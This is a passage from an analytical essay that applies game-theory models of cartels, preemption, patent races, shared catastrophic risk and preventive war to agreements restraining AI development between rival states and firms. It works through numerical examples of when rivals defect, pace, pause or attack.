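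Fabra adds that punishment requires spare capacity. If firms are already selling everything they can make, they cannot flood the market to punish a cheat, so collusion can be hardest in a boom after all. Similarly, if state B's main threat is to start racing again, the strength of that threat depends on the chips and researchers B has kept.

Governments seem to respond to the same incentives. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990) applies the cartel argument to two countries that have agreed on low tariffs. A large country can use a tariff to push down the price it pays foreign sellers, and it gains more by doing so when it imports more. A surge in imports therefore increases the temptation to break the agreement, which can survive only if it lets tariffs rise for a while.

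Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, tested this on American tariffs against 49 countries between 1997 and 2006. They mainly studied antidumping tariffs, which World Trade Organization rules allow under certain conditions. A new antidumping tariff was 35% more likely when the recent growth of imports from a country was one standard deviation higher. It was 88% more likely when supply and demand were one standard deviation less responsive to price, which lets the importing country gain more from a tariff. It was 76% less likely in sectors where imports were one standard deviation more volatile, as the theory also predicts, because a surge there is less unusual.

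Domestic politics could produce some of the same patterns, because local firms hurt by a surge in imports ask for protection. Bown and Crowley added measures of employment, industry concentration and inventories, and their main results held. But the evidence comes from one country, and the gain from a tariff on one product is tiny compared with military dominance. The evidence also shows a country loosening its commitments at the predicted times, not abandoning the agreement.

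An AI agreement would be harder to relax in this way. When two countries agree on a higher tariff, each has less to gain by raising its own tariff further, but a higher compute cap moves both closer to the threshold and gives each more to gain by cheating. In the small model, a higher cap that cut the distance from twelve months to six would raise the expected gain from 0 to 23. Any relief would have to take another form, such as freer use of existing AI models.

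### Why a foreseen peak brings defection forward

If A had no rival to fear, it would delay cheating even after it expected to gain from it. Six months from the threshold, A expects to gain 23 by cheating, but if the progress the agreement permits will soon bring it within three months, it can wait and expect to gain 50. Its best plan is to comply until the last days before the threshold and then cheat.

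This plan becomes dangerous if B is just as close to the threshold and thinks the same way. Suppose each side loses 50 if the other's breach succeeds and nothing if it fails. One month from the threshold, A expects to gain 80 if it cheats first and to lose 41 if B does. Both sides can see that neither will want to be second at that point, so each has a reason to cheat slightly earlier, and then earlier still as it expects the other to do the same.

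Reasoning like this, from the end of a game back to its beginning, is called *backward induction*. Here it stops just under 14 months from the threshold, where going first is no better than going second. When one side breaks the agreement at that point, both expect to lose about 3, so both would have preferred to keep the agreement, which was worth 0. They break it almost two months before a party with no rival to fear would have gained from cheating.

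The argument comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985). Two firms can each adopt a new technology whose cost is falling. Both would like to wait until it is cheaper, but the first to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows. Each firm therefore faces the threat of *preemption*, meaning that the other will adopt first. According to *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016), this threat makes one firm adopt so early that leading is worth no more than following, which eliminates everything the firms could have gained by waiting.

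Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception when the gain from going first is small enough. The firms can then both wait and adopt together at a late date that suits them better. Two states might similarly plan to cross a threshold together through a joint project. Suppose crossing together would be worth 60 to each. In the small model, A would expect more than 60 from going alone once within about 2.3 months of the threshold, so A might break the plan before the date arrived. If crossing first were worth only 50, going alone would never be better than crossing together.

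Even then, the plan relies on a very fast response. Fudenberg and Tirole assume that firms can react instantly, so a firm that adopts a moment early gains almost nothing before the other one follows. Steg examined firms that can act only at fixed intervals, such as once a month. A firm that moves one month before the agreed date then keeps its lead for at least that month. Each firm wants to do this, so the date keeps moving earlier, one month at a time.

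In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone. Steg proved that only one equilibrium with identical strategies remains, and that it approaches the early, wasteful adoption as the intervals become very short. Adopting together at the late date is only an approximate equilibrium, which holds if the firms ignore very small gains. For an AI agreement, the interval corresponds to the time a side needs to notice a violation and respond. If B needs six months, A's gain from moving early is not small.

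An agreement can also break down at an unpredictable time. Steg found other equilibria in which two firms that can react instantly plan to adopt together at a late date, but may move earlier at random. At some moments before that date, each firm thinks there is a small chance that the other will adopt in the next instant. The risk of ending up second cancels what a firm could gain by waiting for a better moment, so neither is sure whether to move or wait. Two states in this position might keep their agreement for years, but neither could eliminate the risk of collapse.

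Backward induction also requires each side to know roughly how far away the threshold is and to expect the other to reason just as carefully. If neither knows where the threshold lies, they have no definite last moment to reason backwards from.

### How the gap between rivals matters

So far A and B have been equally close to the threshold. When one is ahead, their incentives differ. Economists have studied this difference through patent races, in which firms compete to be first to a discovery.

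*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) describes two competitors moving towards a finish line, where progress depends partly on luck. In the model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. A breach could therefore start a fiercer race if it lets the follower draw level than if it extends the leader's lead.

Laboratory tests of such races give mixed support for this picture. In *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment based on the Harris and Vickers model, tied players invested more as they neared the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind. Another experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, did find that tied players made the most effort, leaders less, and followers the least.

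Under some conditions, a tiny head start can also end a race by making every rival give up, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. A small head start secures much less if a firm that has fallen behind can still jump into the lead, for example through a lucky discovery. If it cannot, even a short breach might settle the contest, so the temptation to cheat is greater.

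In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model AI development as a race between two states that start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Any discovery could be "transformative AI", which ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which one will be. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

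Stafford and Trager looked for a deal that both states would keep without outside enforcement. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which may be a race that lasts until one of them wins.

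When ordinary AI advances are worth little, an agreement on AI restraint is easiest if the leader is far ahead, because a distant laggard has no reason to keep investing. When ordinary advances are worth more, the laggard would keep researching at any distance, and the agreement may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

In the draft's worked case, the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning in each period, and the deal holds when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning and prefers to race. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it no longer wants to share. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing to equal the benefit of winning, the deal failed at every gap. The laggard would have accepted it, but the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share anything.

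High stakes can therefore make a leader more willing to make concessions in return for safety from a close rival. In the small model of states A and B, however, a larger prize only made cheating more tempting, because A could not lose a race if it stayed in the agreement.

Stafford and Trager also examined a deal in which the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge. The gap between them then grows with every discovery. At some point, the laggard would be too far behind to resume the race, and the leader could stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying earlier. In some cases, this reasoning extends all the way back to the start, and they never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

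In one version of the model, the laggard can do research that the leader can't observe unless it causes an accident. The laggard still prefers to comply with the deal for some parameter values, for instance if transformative AI is probably many discoveries away. It would then have to pay for secret research and risk exposure for a long time before it had much chance of winning, as with a breach at 24 months in the small model.

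The draft assumes that each new discovery has the same chance of being decisive, however many came before it. The expected distance to the finish therefore never shrinks, so the draft leaves out the temptation that would arise if the states entered a final stretch in which cheating suddenly became worthwhile. Stafford and Trager's conditions for a deal at a middling gap between the states include a low chance that any given discovery is decisive. If new evidence convinced both states that this chance had become high, an agreement that had worked for years could stop being worth keeping, even though the gap had not changed.

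## When the danger of crossing is shared: models in which rivals hold back

If a state gains 100 by crossing a threshold but has a chance *x* of causing a disaster and losing 200 instead, crossing is worthwhile only when *x* is below one third. A shared danger can therefore remove the temptation that an advantage threshold creates, but the risk has to be large. In the small model of states A and B, A gained on balance by cheating in the last twelve months before the threshold. A 10% risk of disaster shortens that period only to about ten months, a 20% risk shortens it to eight, and a risk of one third eliminates it.

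This calculation assumes that nobody crosses if A holds back. Suppose instead that *x* is 40% and B may be about to cross. Crossing first is worth −20 to A. If B crosses first, A faces the same 40% risk of losing 200 and otherwise loses 50, so it expects −110. A would rather cross first than let B do so, although both would be better off if neither crossed. A holds back only if it thinks B's chance of crossing is below about 18%.

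*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even an enormous disaster does not deter rivals from deploying their AI early, because the disaster appears in every rival's payoff and so cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy. This changes if one side's decision to stop leads the other to stop too, because restraint then lowers the total risk instead of only changing who causes the disaster. Models in which rivals hold back all assume, in some form, that one side's restraint leads to the other's.

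### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, an early model by Armstrong and colleagues, lets each team choose how much safety to give up for speed, but no team can respond to what it sees the others do. According to MIRI's published abstract, extra teams and enmity between them are especially dangerous if taking risks matters more than skill. A highly skilled team can win despite some caution, but the least careful team tends to win when the contest mostly rewards risk-taking.

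The model also limits how bad a disaster can be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a limit makes losing control of AI no worse than being dominated by a rival. A team that expects to lose to a bitter enemy then has no more to fear from a disaster than from defeat. Later models let disaster be worse than defeat, or let rivals respond to each other's restraint.

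### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh study when companies would do so without government intervention. They model two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Each picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on keeping AI under control, moves forward at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms can outrun it, and it catches up when they pause.

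Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the safety threshold. It can then strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which disasters arrive. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the average wait is 1/0.9, or about 1.1 units of the model's time. The hazard may rise as the firm moves further above the threshold. Because the hazard comes from capabilities that already exist, a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

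Until a disaster, a firm earns profits at the rate:

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give a race from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise.

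| Effective hazard | Equilibria when each firm responds only to the current position |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race, and cannot keep pacing together |
| Between the two cutoffs | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at all times is not |

The cutoffs compare the risk a firm avoids by slowing down with the growth it gives up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½. Slowing from full speed to the speed of safety costs a firm 2 × ½ = 1 in profit growth. If its rival slows as well, the firm avoids 1 × ½ of harm from the rival's progress, so the net cost falls to ½. Joint pacing is therefore better than joint racing once the hazard exceeds ½. If the hazard exceeds 1, the firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

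Their case has an effective hazard of 0.9, between these cutoffs. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth:

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400

Racing forever is worth:

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.345

The firms are in a stag hunt. Both would be about 16% better off if they both paced, but neither can achieve that gain by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leading firm slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up and then races again, its payoff is 0.340 instead of 0.345, because it gives up its lead for a short period of safety.

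The threat that both firms will race forever if either speeds up can keep them pacing. For hazards up to the higher cutoff, this works whenever each firm gets at least as much from joint pacing as from joint racing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. The firms never reach the kind of last moment at which cheating became irresistible in the small model, because the safety threshold keeps moving ahead with them.

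That difference also limits how far the result applies to an advantage threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits rise smoothly with capability, and no lead lets a firm eliminate its rival. If such a lead lay just beyond the safety threshold, a firm might accept a short period of danger to get it.

Faster progress on safety favours restraint because firms then give up less growth by pacing themselves. If *g* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly enough with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

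### Why restraint can fail beyond the threshold

The shared danger holds the firms back only over a narrow range. Below the safety threshold they race, because doing so carries no risk. They pause to let safety catch up when they are level with each other and just above the threshold, but they race again when they are far above it.

This is because a pause does not end the danger until safety has caught up. A short pause gives up little growth for lasting safety, but during a long one the firms lose more growth and may well suffer a disaster before they are safe. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, level firms pause only when they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. If both race from the threshold, they pass this point after about 0.12 units of time, roughly a ninth of the average wait for a disaster.

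The two firms may agree at every stage about how dangerous their technology is, yet hold back at one moment and race soon after. An agreement based on shared danger therefore has to be in place by the time they reach the threshold. If they negotiate only after racing past it, the risk they already face may no longer give them a reason to stop.

### How much secrecy an agreement can survive

In the basic version, firms can see each other's capabilities immediately. In the version with a lag, new capabilities stay hidden until they are deployed, and they bring neither profits nor risk before then.

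The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to their example, with a hazard that is the same at every distance above the threshold. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every row.

| Hazard | Value of racing | Farthest above safety that level firms still pause | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | They never pause | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
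| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.08 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing continues as long as the lag is no more than about 0.61 units of time, during which a secret racer would gain a lead of 0.30. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum lag is only about a seventh as long. Above a hazard of 1, even a firm that could hide its progress forever would be worse off racing, because the danger would outweigh the extra growth.

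Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research. This would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag they consider, because when firms start level, one that slows down alone does not hold back the frontier.

### How far rivals go before they stop

Firms in that model can resume development after a pause, but in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms develops at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. They continue to earn from what they have built.

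If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where it would stop if it wrongly believed, at every moment, that its rival was about to stop.

In one of their examples, firms share a market according to their relative capabilities, and better technology also makes the market more valuable. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. With the middle values they use for the other parameters, the lower limit comes after about 1.9 units of time, at a hazard of 0.43, and the upper limit after about 3.5 units, at a hazard of 0.8. Competition can therefore push two firms to accept almost twice the hazard that a firm without a serious rival would accept.

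Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit, because at that point each prefers to stop if the other does, and each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Backward induction, which led to earlier defection in the small model, leads both firms to stop here.

This reasoning weakens when news of a stop arrives late. Until its rival finds out, a firm that has stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from the rival's work. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. With faster detection, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, at least under some conditions on profits and risk. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may overshoot the upper limit while each waits for the other. When detection is very fast, they overshoot only slightly, because a firm that holds out gains only a brief advantage.

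### Why faster detection can make matters worse

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm worry that its rival may be irrational and never stop. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With little trust, both firms race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms may stop immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
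- With high trust, two rational firms might still race forever, but the greatest possible chance of this falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster detection reduced the temptation to cheat in the small model, and a shorter lag helped firms to pace. When firms doubt whether they can trust each other, faster detection can have the opposite effect. In the numerical example in *Racing to Ruin*, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever is worth about 1.2. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational.

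| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 units | Rational firms may stop together, or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 units | Both firms always race forever |
| Less than 0.56 units | A firm may gain by stopping first |

Suppose the firms plan to stop together on a certain date, but either could secretly continue until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If confirmation arrives slowly, continuing is a bad idea, because the firm may have to race for a long time at great risk. If it arrives sooner, waiting is less risky, so each firm waits for the other to stop, and neither does. If it arrives sooner still, a firm can reasonably stop first, because a rational rival will follow almost at once.

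Even with instant detection, Fudenberg and Koh's bound allows a 30% chance that two rational firms with this level of trust race forever. The firms can cooperate with as little as 8% trust only because stopping together is worth so much more than racing in this example. If the benefit of stopping were smaller, they would need more trust.

The example also assumes that stopping removes the danger. If the danger instead persists after firms stop, a higher level of risk can prolong the race. A firm then continues as long as its proportional gain from further progress exceeds:

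increase in hazard from further progress / (discount rate + existing hazard)

Suppose further progress would raise profits at a rate of 0.5 and the hazard at a rate of 0.2, and the discount rate is 0.1. If the existing hazard is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.2 = 1, and the firm stops. If the hazard is already 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.2/1 = 0.2, and the firm carries on. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. A firm that already expects disaster values its future less, so it has less to lose from a little extra danger.

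### When states might accept a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues apply the idea of shared danger to two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. A safe victory is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, in which case both states lose *C* each.

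Suppose the states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and expects 0.5. With the smallest technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%. It expects:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause is then stable. But *C* would have to be above about 8.9 for a state to pause while its rival raced. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both states pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. Below 1.6, both always race.

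A large gap between the states creates a different problem, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a reason to race. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard then prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The "pause" in this model ends with one of the states safely building superintelligence and taking the prize, so it resembles a slow, perfectly safe race more than a ban. A state that gave up the prize for decades or for good would suffer a loss that the model does not include, so the threshold of 1.6 may not apply to it.

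Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as harmful, though they acknowledge that competition still dominates. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not measure *C*, which represents how national leaders weigh a catastrophe against victory.

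In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same conclusion from a premise held by people who want to race. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they argue that a leap in capabilities fast enough to bring that advantage would also make the AI harder to control. A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A government that expects superintelligence to bring such an advantage therefore has good reason to fear superintelligence.

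They conclude from this that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. But they also show why fear of disaster may not be enough to make states hold back. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, and considers that outcome as bad as the disaster. It would then prefer to build. Given the 10% risk, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would do the same.

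Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives a much more hopeful picture. Two of its entries appear to be swapped, because as printed each state would do better by cooperating whatever the other did. With those entries corrected, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than one in nine likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that states could prefer mutual restraint to a race, but how much trust the states need depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

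### When rivals disagree about the risk

The main weakness of these models is that rivals hold back only if both believe the risk is high. Suppose the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* disagree about the hazard. One thinks it is 0.9 and is willing to pace. The other thinks it is 0.4, expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, and races. The more worried firm then races too, because a hazard of 0.9 is not enough to make it slow down alone. One optimistic firm can therefore start a race that both join, even if the other firm's fear is justified.

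Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, but their formulas show how much such beliefs could matter. Suppose racing gives the same speed boost as before, and a state of equal strength is deciding whether to join its rival in a pause. If it thinks racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, it pauses when *C* is above 1.6. At 5%, *C* has to be above 6.8, and at 1%, above about 38. A government confident in its engineers might therefore refuse a pause even if it agreed that a disaster would be terrible.

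*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might also knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that even responsible actors will probably disagree about what is safe.

Sharing test results might not settle such disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the roots of disagreements about existential risk from AI. About 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, and 19% facts. Two governments could accept the same evidence about what a model can do and still disagree about whether the next one would escape control.

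Each side also has a reason to exaggerate the danger. If A wants to be the only one developing the technology, it benefits from persuading B that the technology is too dangerous to build. B may therefore discount A's warnings, even sincere ones. B would have more reason to believe them if A stopped a project in which it was clearly ahead.

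## The rival's choice: when to attack, sabotage or buy off the side that is ahead

So far, state B has only had to notice a breach and respond to it. As state A approaches an advantage threshold, B also has to decide whether to let A reach it. B can attack, sabotage A's project, or offer A something in return for stopping. B may want to act even if A has kept to the agreement, because it might be unable to resist A once A has passed the threshold.

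### How a shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which can lead a declining state to attack before its rival grows stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out Fearon's model of such a war. Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 a year, such as territory. The winner of a war takes the whole prize, but the war permanently destroys a share *c* of its value. A's chance of winning will rise by Δ next year and then stay the same. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, B attacks now when:

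Δ × (1 − *c*) > *c*

The left side is how much more A could secure by fighting after the shift than before it. The right side is the surplus the two states save by avoiding war.

Suppose A's chance of winning is about to jump from 40% to 80%, and war would destroy 20% of the prize. The 0.4 increase times the 0.8 of the prize that would survive is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 destroyed, so B attacks. By fighting now, B expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. If B waits, A will be able to secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves B with 0.36.

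Both states would prefer splitting the prize equally forever to fighting, since A expects only 0.32 from a war today. A would promise this split, but B knows that A would demand more after the shift. With these losses from war, any jump of more than 25 percentage points makes B attack.

The speed of the shift matters because A can compensate B while A is still weak. Suppose both states value each year 10% less than the one before, and A's chance of winning rises by ten points a year for four years. If A lets B have the whole prize in the meantime, B gets the equivalent of 0.58 a year, which is better than war.

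If A's chance instead stays at 40% for several years and then jumps to 80%, B is better off at peace until the last year before the jump. Then the most A can offer B is the whole prize for one more year and 0.36 a year after that. This is worth about 0.42 a year, so B attacks. A distant threshold can therefore leave the two states at peace for years and still cause a war just before A reaches it.

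*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that the same condition explains why bargaining fails in several models of conflict inside states, including coups and civil wars. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the surplus from a peaceful settlement.

Concessions can also shift power. When states bargain over a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights, each concession makes the giver less able to resist the next demand. In a model that Powell takes from Fearon, this does not lead to war if small concessions change the balance only slightly. War can follow if a concession makes the balance jump, for example by handing over a mountain pass. In Powell's version, with the same 20% cost of war, the jump must be at least 25 points to ensure a war. The same problem could arise if a state gave its rival advanced chips or AI models in return for restraint, because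 one more shipment might bring the rival within reach of the threshold.

A large advantage from striking first also makes promises hard to believe. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if it struck first and 40% if B did, and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. A needs at least 0.6 of the prize to hold back and B needs at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but he does not find them arguing that somebody would have to attack however they settled their disputes. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

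### When the shift is a choice

In Fearon's model, A grows stronger whatever anyone does. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro assume instead that A chooses whether to invest in new military power. The political scientist Matthew Kocher explains their argument in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. New weapons take time to build, so B can attack before they are ready if it sees A start building. A knows this and never starts, so the shift in power that would have caused a war does not happen.

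War can therefore happen only if B is unsure what A is doing. Suppose new weapons would be worth 40 to A and cost 5 to develop, and B attacks in time to stop them if it discovers the programme. A gains by trying only if the chance of discovery is below 87.5%, since at that level its expected benefit is 12.5% of 40, or 5, which just covers the cost of development.

If B's intelligence is worse than this, A may build in secret. B knows that A has a reason to hide a programme, so it may attack without proof and then find that no programme existed. Debs and Monteiro interpret the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a war of this kind.

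Kocher concludes that the United States could probably deter China from building a navy able to project power around the world, because the effort would take decades and be easy to see. But an AI breakthrough might be fast and hard to see, since satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm. And if A gets close to the threshold through permitted progress, it makes no decision that B could deter until the final step.

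### Watching and waiting

Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), model a state that tries to build nuclear weapons while a rival watches. If A is the builder and B the watcher, the programme works as follows:

- A starts in the first stage. In each period that it invests, it has a chance ε of reaching the second stage.
- Once in the second stage, A has a chance λ of completing a weapon in each period, including the one in which it arrives.
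- B has a chance σ in each period of learning which stage A has reached.

Bas and Coe focus on cases where B attacks as soon as it learns that A is in the second stage. They prove that, without a deal, A invests whenever it can. During the first stage, B would rather watch than start a war over a programme that may be far from success. If B learns that A is still in the first stage, its suspicion that A has reached the second drops to zero. If it learns nothing, its suspicion grows, because A has had more time to advance.

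The next table applies their formula to a programme with a 10% chance of reaching the second stage in each period and a 20% chance of finishing from there.

| Periods without news | B's estimate of the chance that A is in the second stage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 7 | 31% |
| 12 | 38% |
| Very many | 44% |

If B attacks once it puts the chance that A has reached the second stage above 30%, it attacks after seven periods without news. There is then a 69% chance that A was still in the first stage and B could have waited. If B would attack only above 50%, it never attacks because of silence alone, since its estimate levels off at 44%. The estimate stops rising because A would probably have finished by now if it had reached the second stage long ago. This assumes that B always learns at once when A succeeds. A state could keep an AI breakthrough secret for a while, and B would then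 have less reason to be reassured by a lack of news.

A may also finish before B discovers that it is close. If B attacks only when it has learned that A is in the second stage, A's chance of success is:

λ / (λ + σ − λσ)

This is an upper limit, because B may also attack on suspicion.

| A's chance of finishing per period | B has a 30% chance of learning A's stage | B has a 60% chance | B has a 90% chance |
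|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 29% | 22% |
| 50% | 77% | 63% | 53% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% | 82% |

Better intelligence about A's progress helps B a great deal when A's final stage is slow. If A has a 20% chance of finishing per period, tripling B's chance of learning A's stage halves A's chance of a surprise success. If A has an 80% chance of finishing per period, the same improvement reduces A's chance of a surprise success only from 93% to 82%. Watching for the start of automated AI research may therefore help less than hoped, because automation might make the final stage very short.

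B attacks, rightly or mistakenly, when it believes A is close, and a surprise success is also possible only in the second stage. Bas and Coe stress that the outcome depends on luck, both in when A's programme advances and in when B finds out. They report that the history of nuclear programmes fits this pattern.

They also warn that delaying a programme or monitoring it more closely may encourage proliferation. In a simpler, one-stage version of their model, B attacks at the outset if A is likely to succeed soon. If somebody slows the programme down, B can wait, which gives A time to succeed eventually. Better monitoring could have a similar effect by making B more confident that it can attack later.

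Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage and missile defence among the other measures that could backfire, and notes that a policy that discourages one state may encourage another. Inspections under an AI agreement might similarly lead B to let A get closer to the threshold than B would otherwise risk. They could also prevent a mistaken attack by confirming that A was still far from the threshold.

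### Paying for restraint

B, which is about to fall behind, can also offer A something in exchange for stopping. This reverses the deal in Stafford and Trager's draft, where the leader compensates the laggard with knowledge.

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, study when states make such deals over nuclear programmes. They find that a deal is possible only if the alternative is a damaging conflict, because avoiding the damage gives the two sides a gain to share. Deals are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the rival believes the programme is close to success.

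B responds with sanctions if A breaks an early deal but goes to war immediately if A breaks a late one, so A has much more reason to comply with a late deal. This suggests why deals are rare in between. At that stage, A may already be too close to success for sanctions to deter it, but still too far away for B to prefer war to waiting.

A late deal has to be more generous because A is closer to getting what it wants. If A expects a generous deal later, it refuses the early one and continues its programme. Suppose B offers A benefits worth 10 a year, starting now. A thinks it has a 70% chance of getting 30 a year starting in four years, and that it will otherwise get nothing. If A values each year's benefits 10% less than the previous year's, it will refuse B's offer and any other below about 14 a year. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports their predictions.

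This complicates the advice to negotiate AI agreements early, while nobody has a lead to protect. A state that expects to become the leader may wait because it thinks its bargaining position will improve, and the prospect of an emergency deal near the threshold would give it another reason to wait. B could weaken A's incentive to wait by convincing A that B would attack or sabotage A's project near the threshold without offering a deal first. But this threat would be hard to make credible, since both states would prefer a deal to a war when the time came.

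William Spaniel is more hopeful about concessions. In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), he argues that a state able to build nuclear weapons will often accept concessions instead, because they can give it most of what the weapons would win without the expense of building them. A holds back because it is already getting a good deal, so it does not have to make a promise that it will later want to break. B keeps making concessions because A could start building if they stopped.

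Whether B can buy A off depends on how much the programme would cost A. In the earlier example, A would get 0.64 a year by crossing the threshold, and B could secure 0.48 by attacking first. If the programme cost A the equivalent of 0.15 a year, crossing would leave A with only 0.49. A would then accept half of the prize, and B would rather keep the other half than attack. If the programme cost only 0.05 a year, A would want at least 0.59, which would leave B with 0.41, so B would attack.

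With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the programme costs A at least 0.12 a year. A nuclear weapons programme is expensive and has little commercial return, but AI research may pay for itself through product sales. A leader in AI could therefore demand much more for stopping than a state with a similar nuclear ambition.

A would settle for less if it thought B would discover a breakout and attack in time, because it would then expect only 0.32 a year from attempting one. Spaniel's argument and Bas and Coe's model both imply that a state that can credibly threaten to stop its rival gets better terms when it tries to buy that rival off.

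### Deterring a rival with the threat of sabotage

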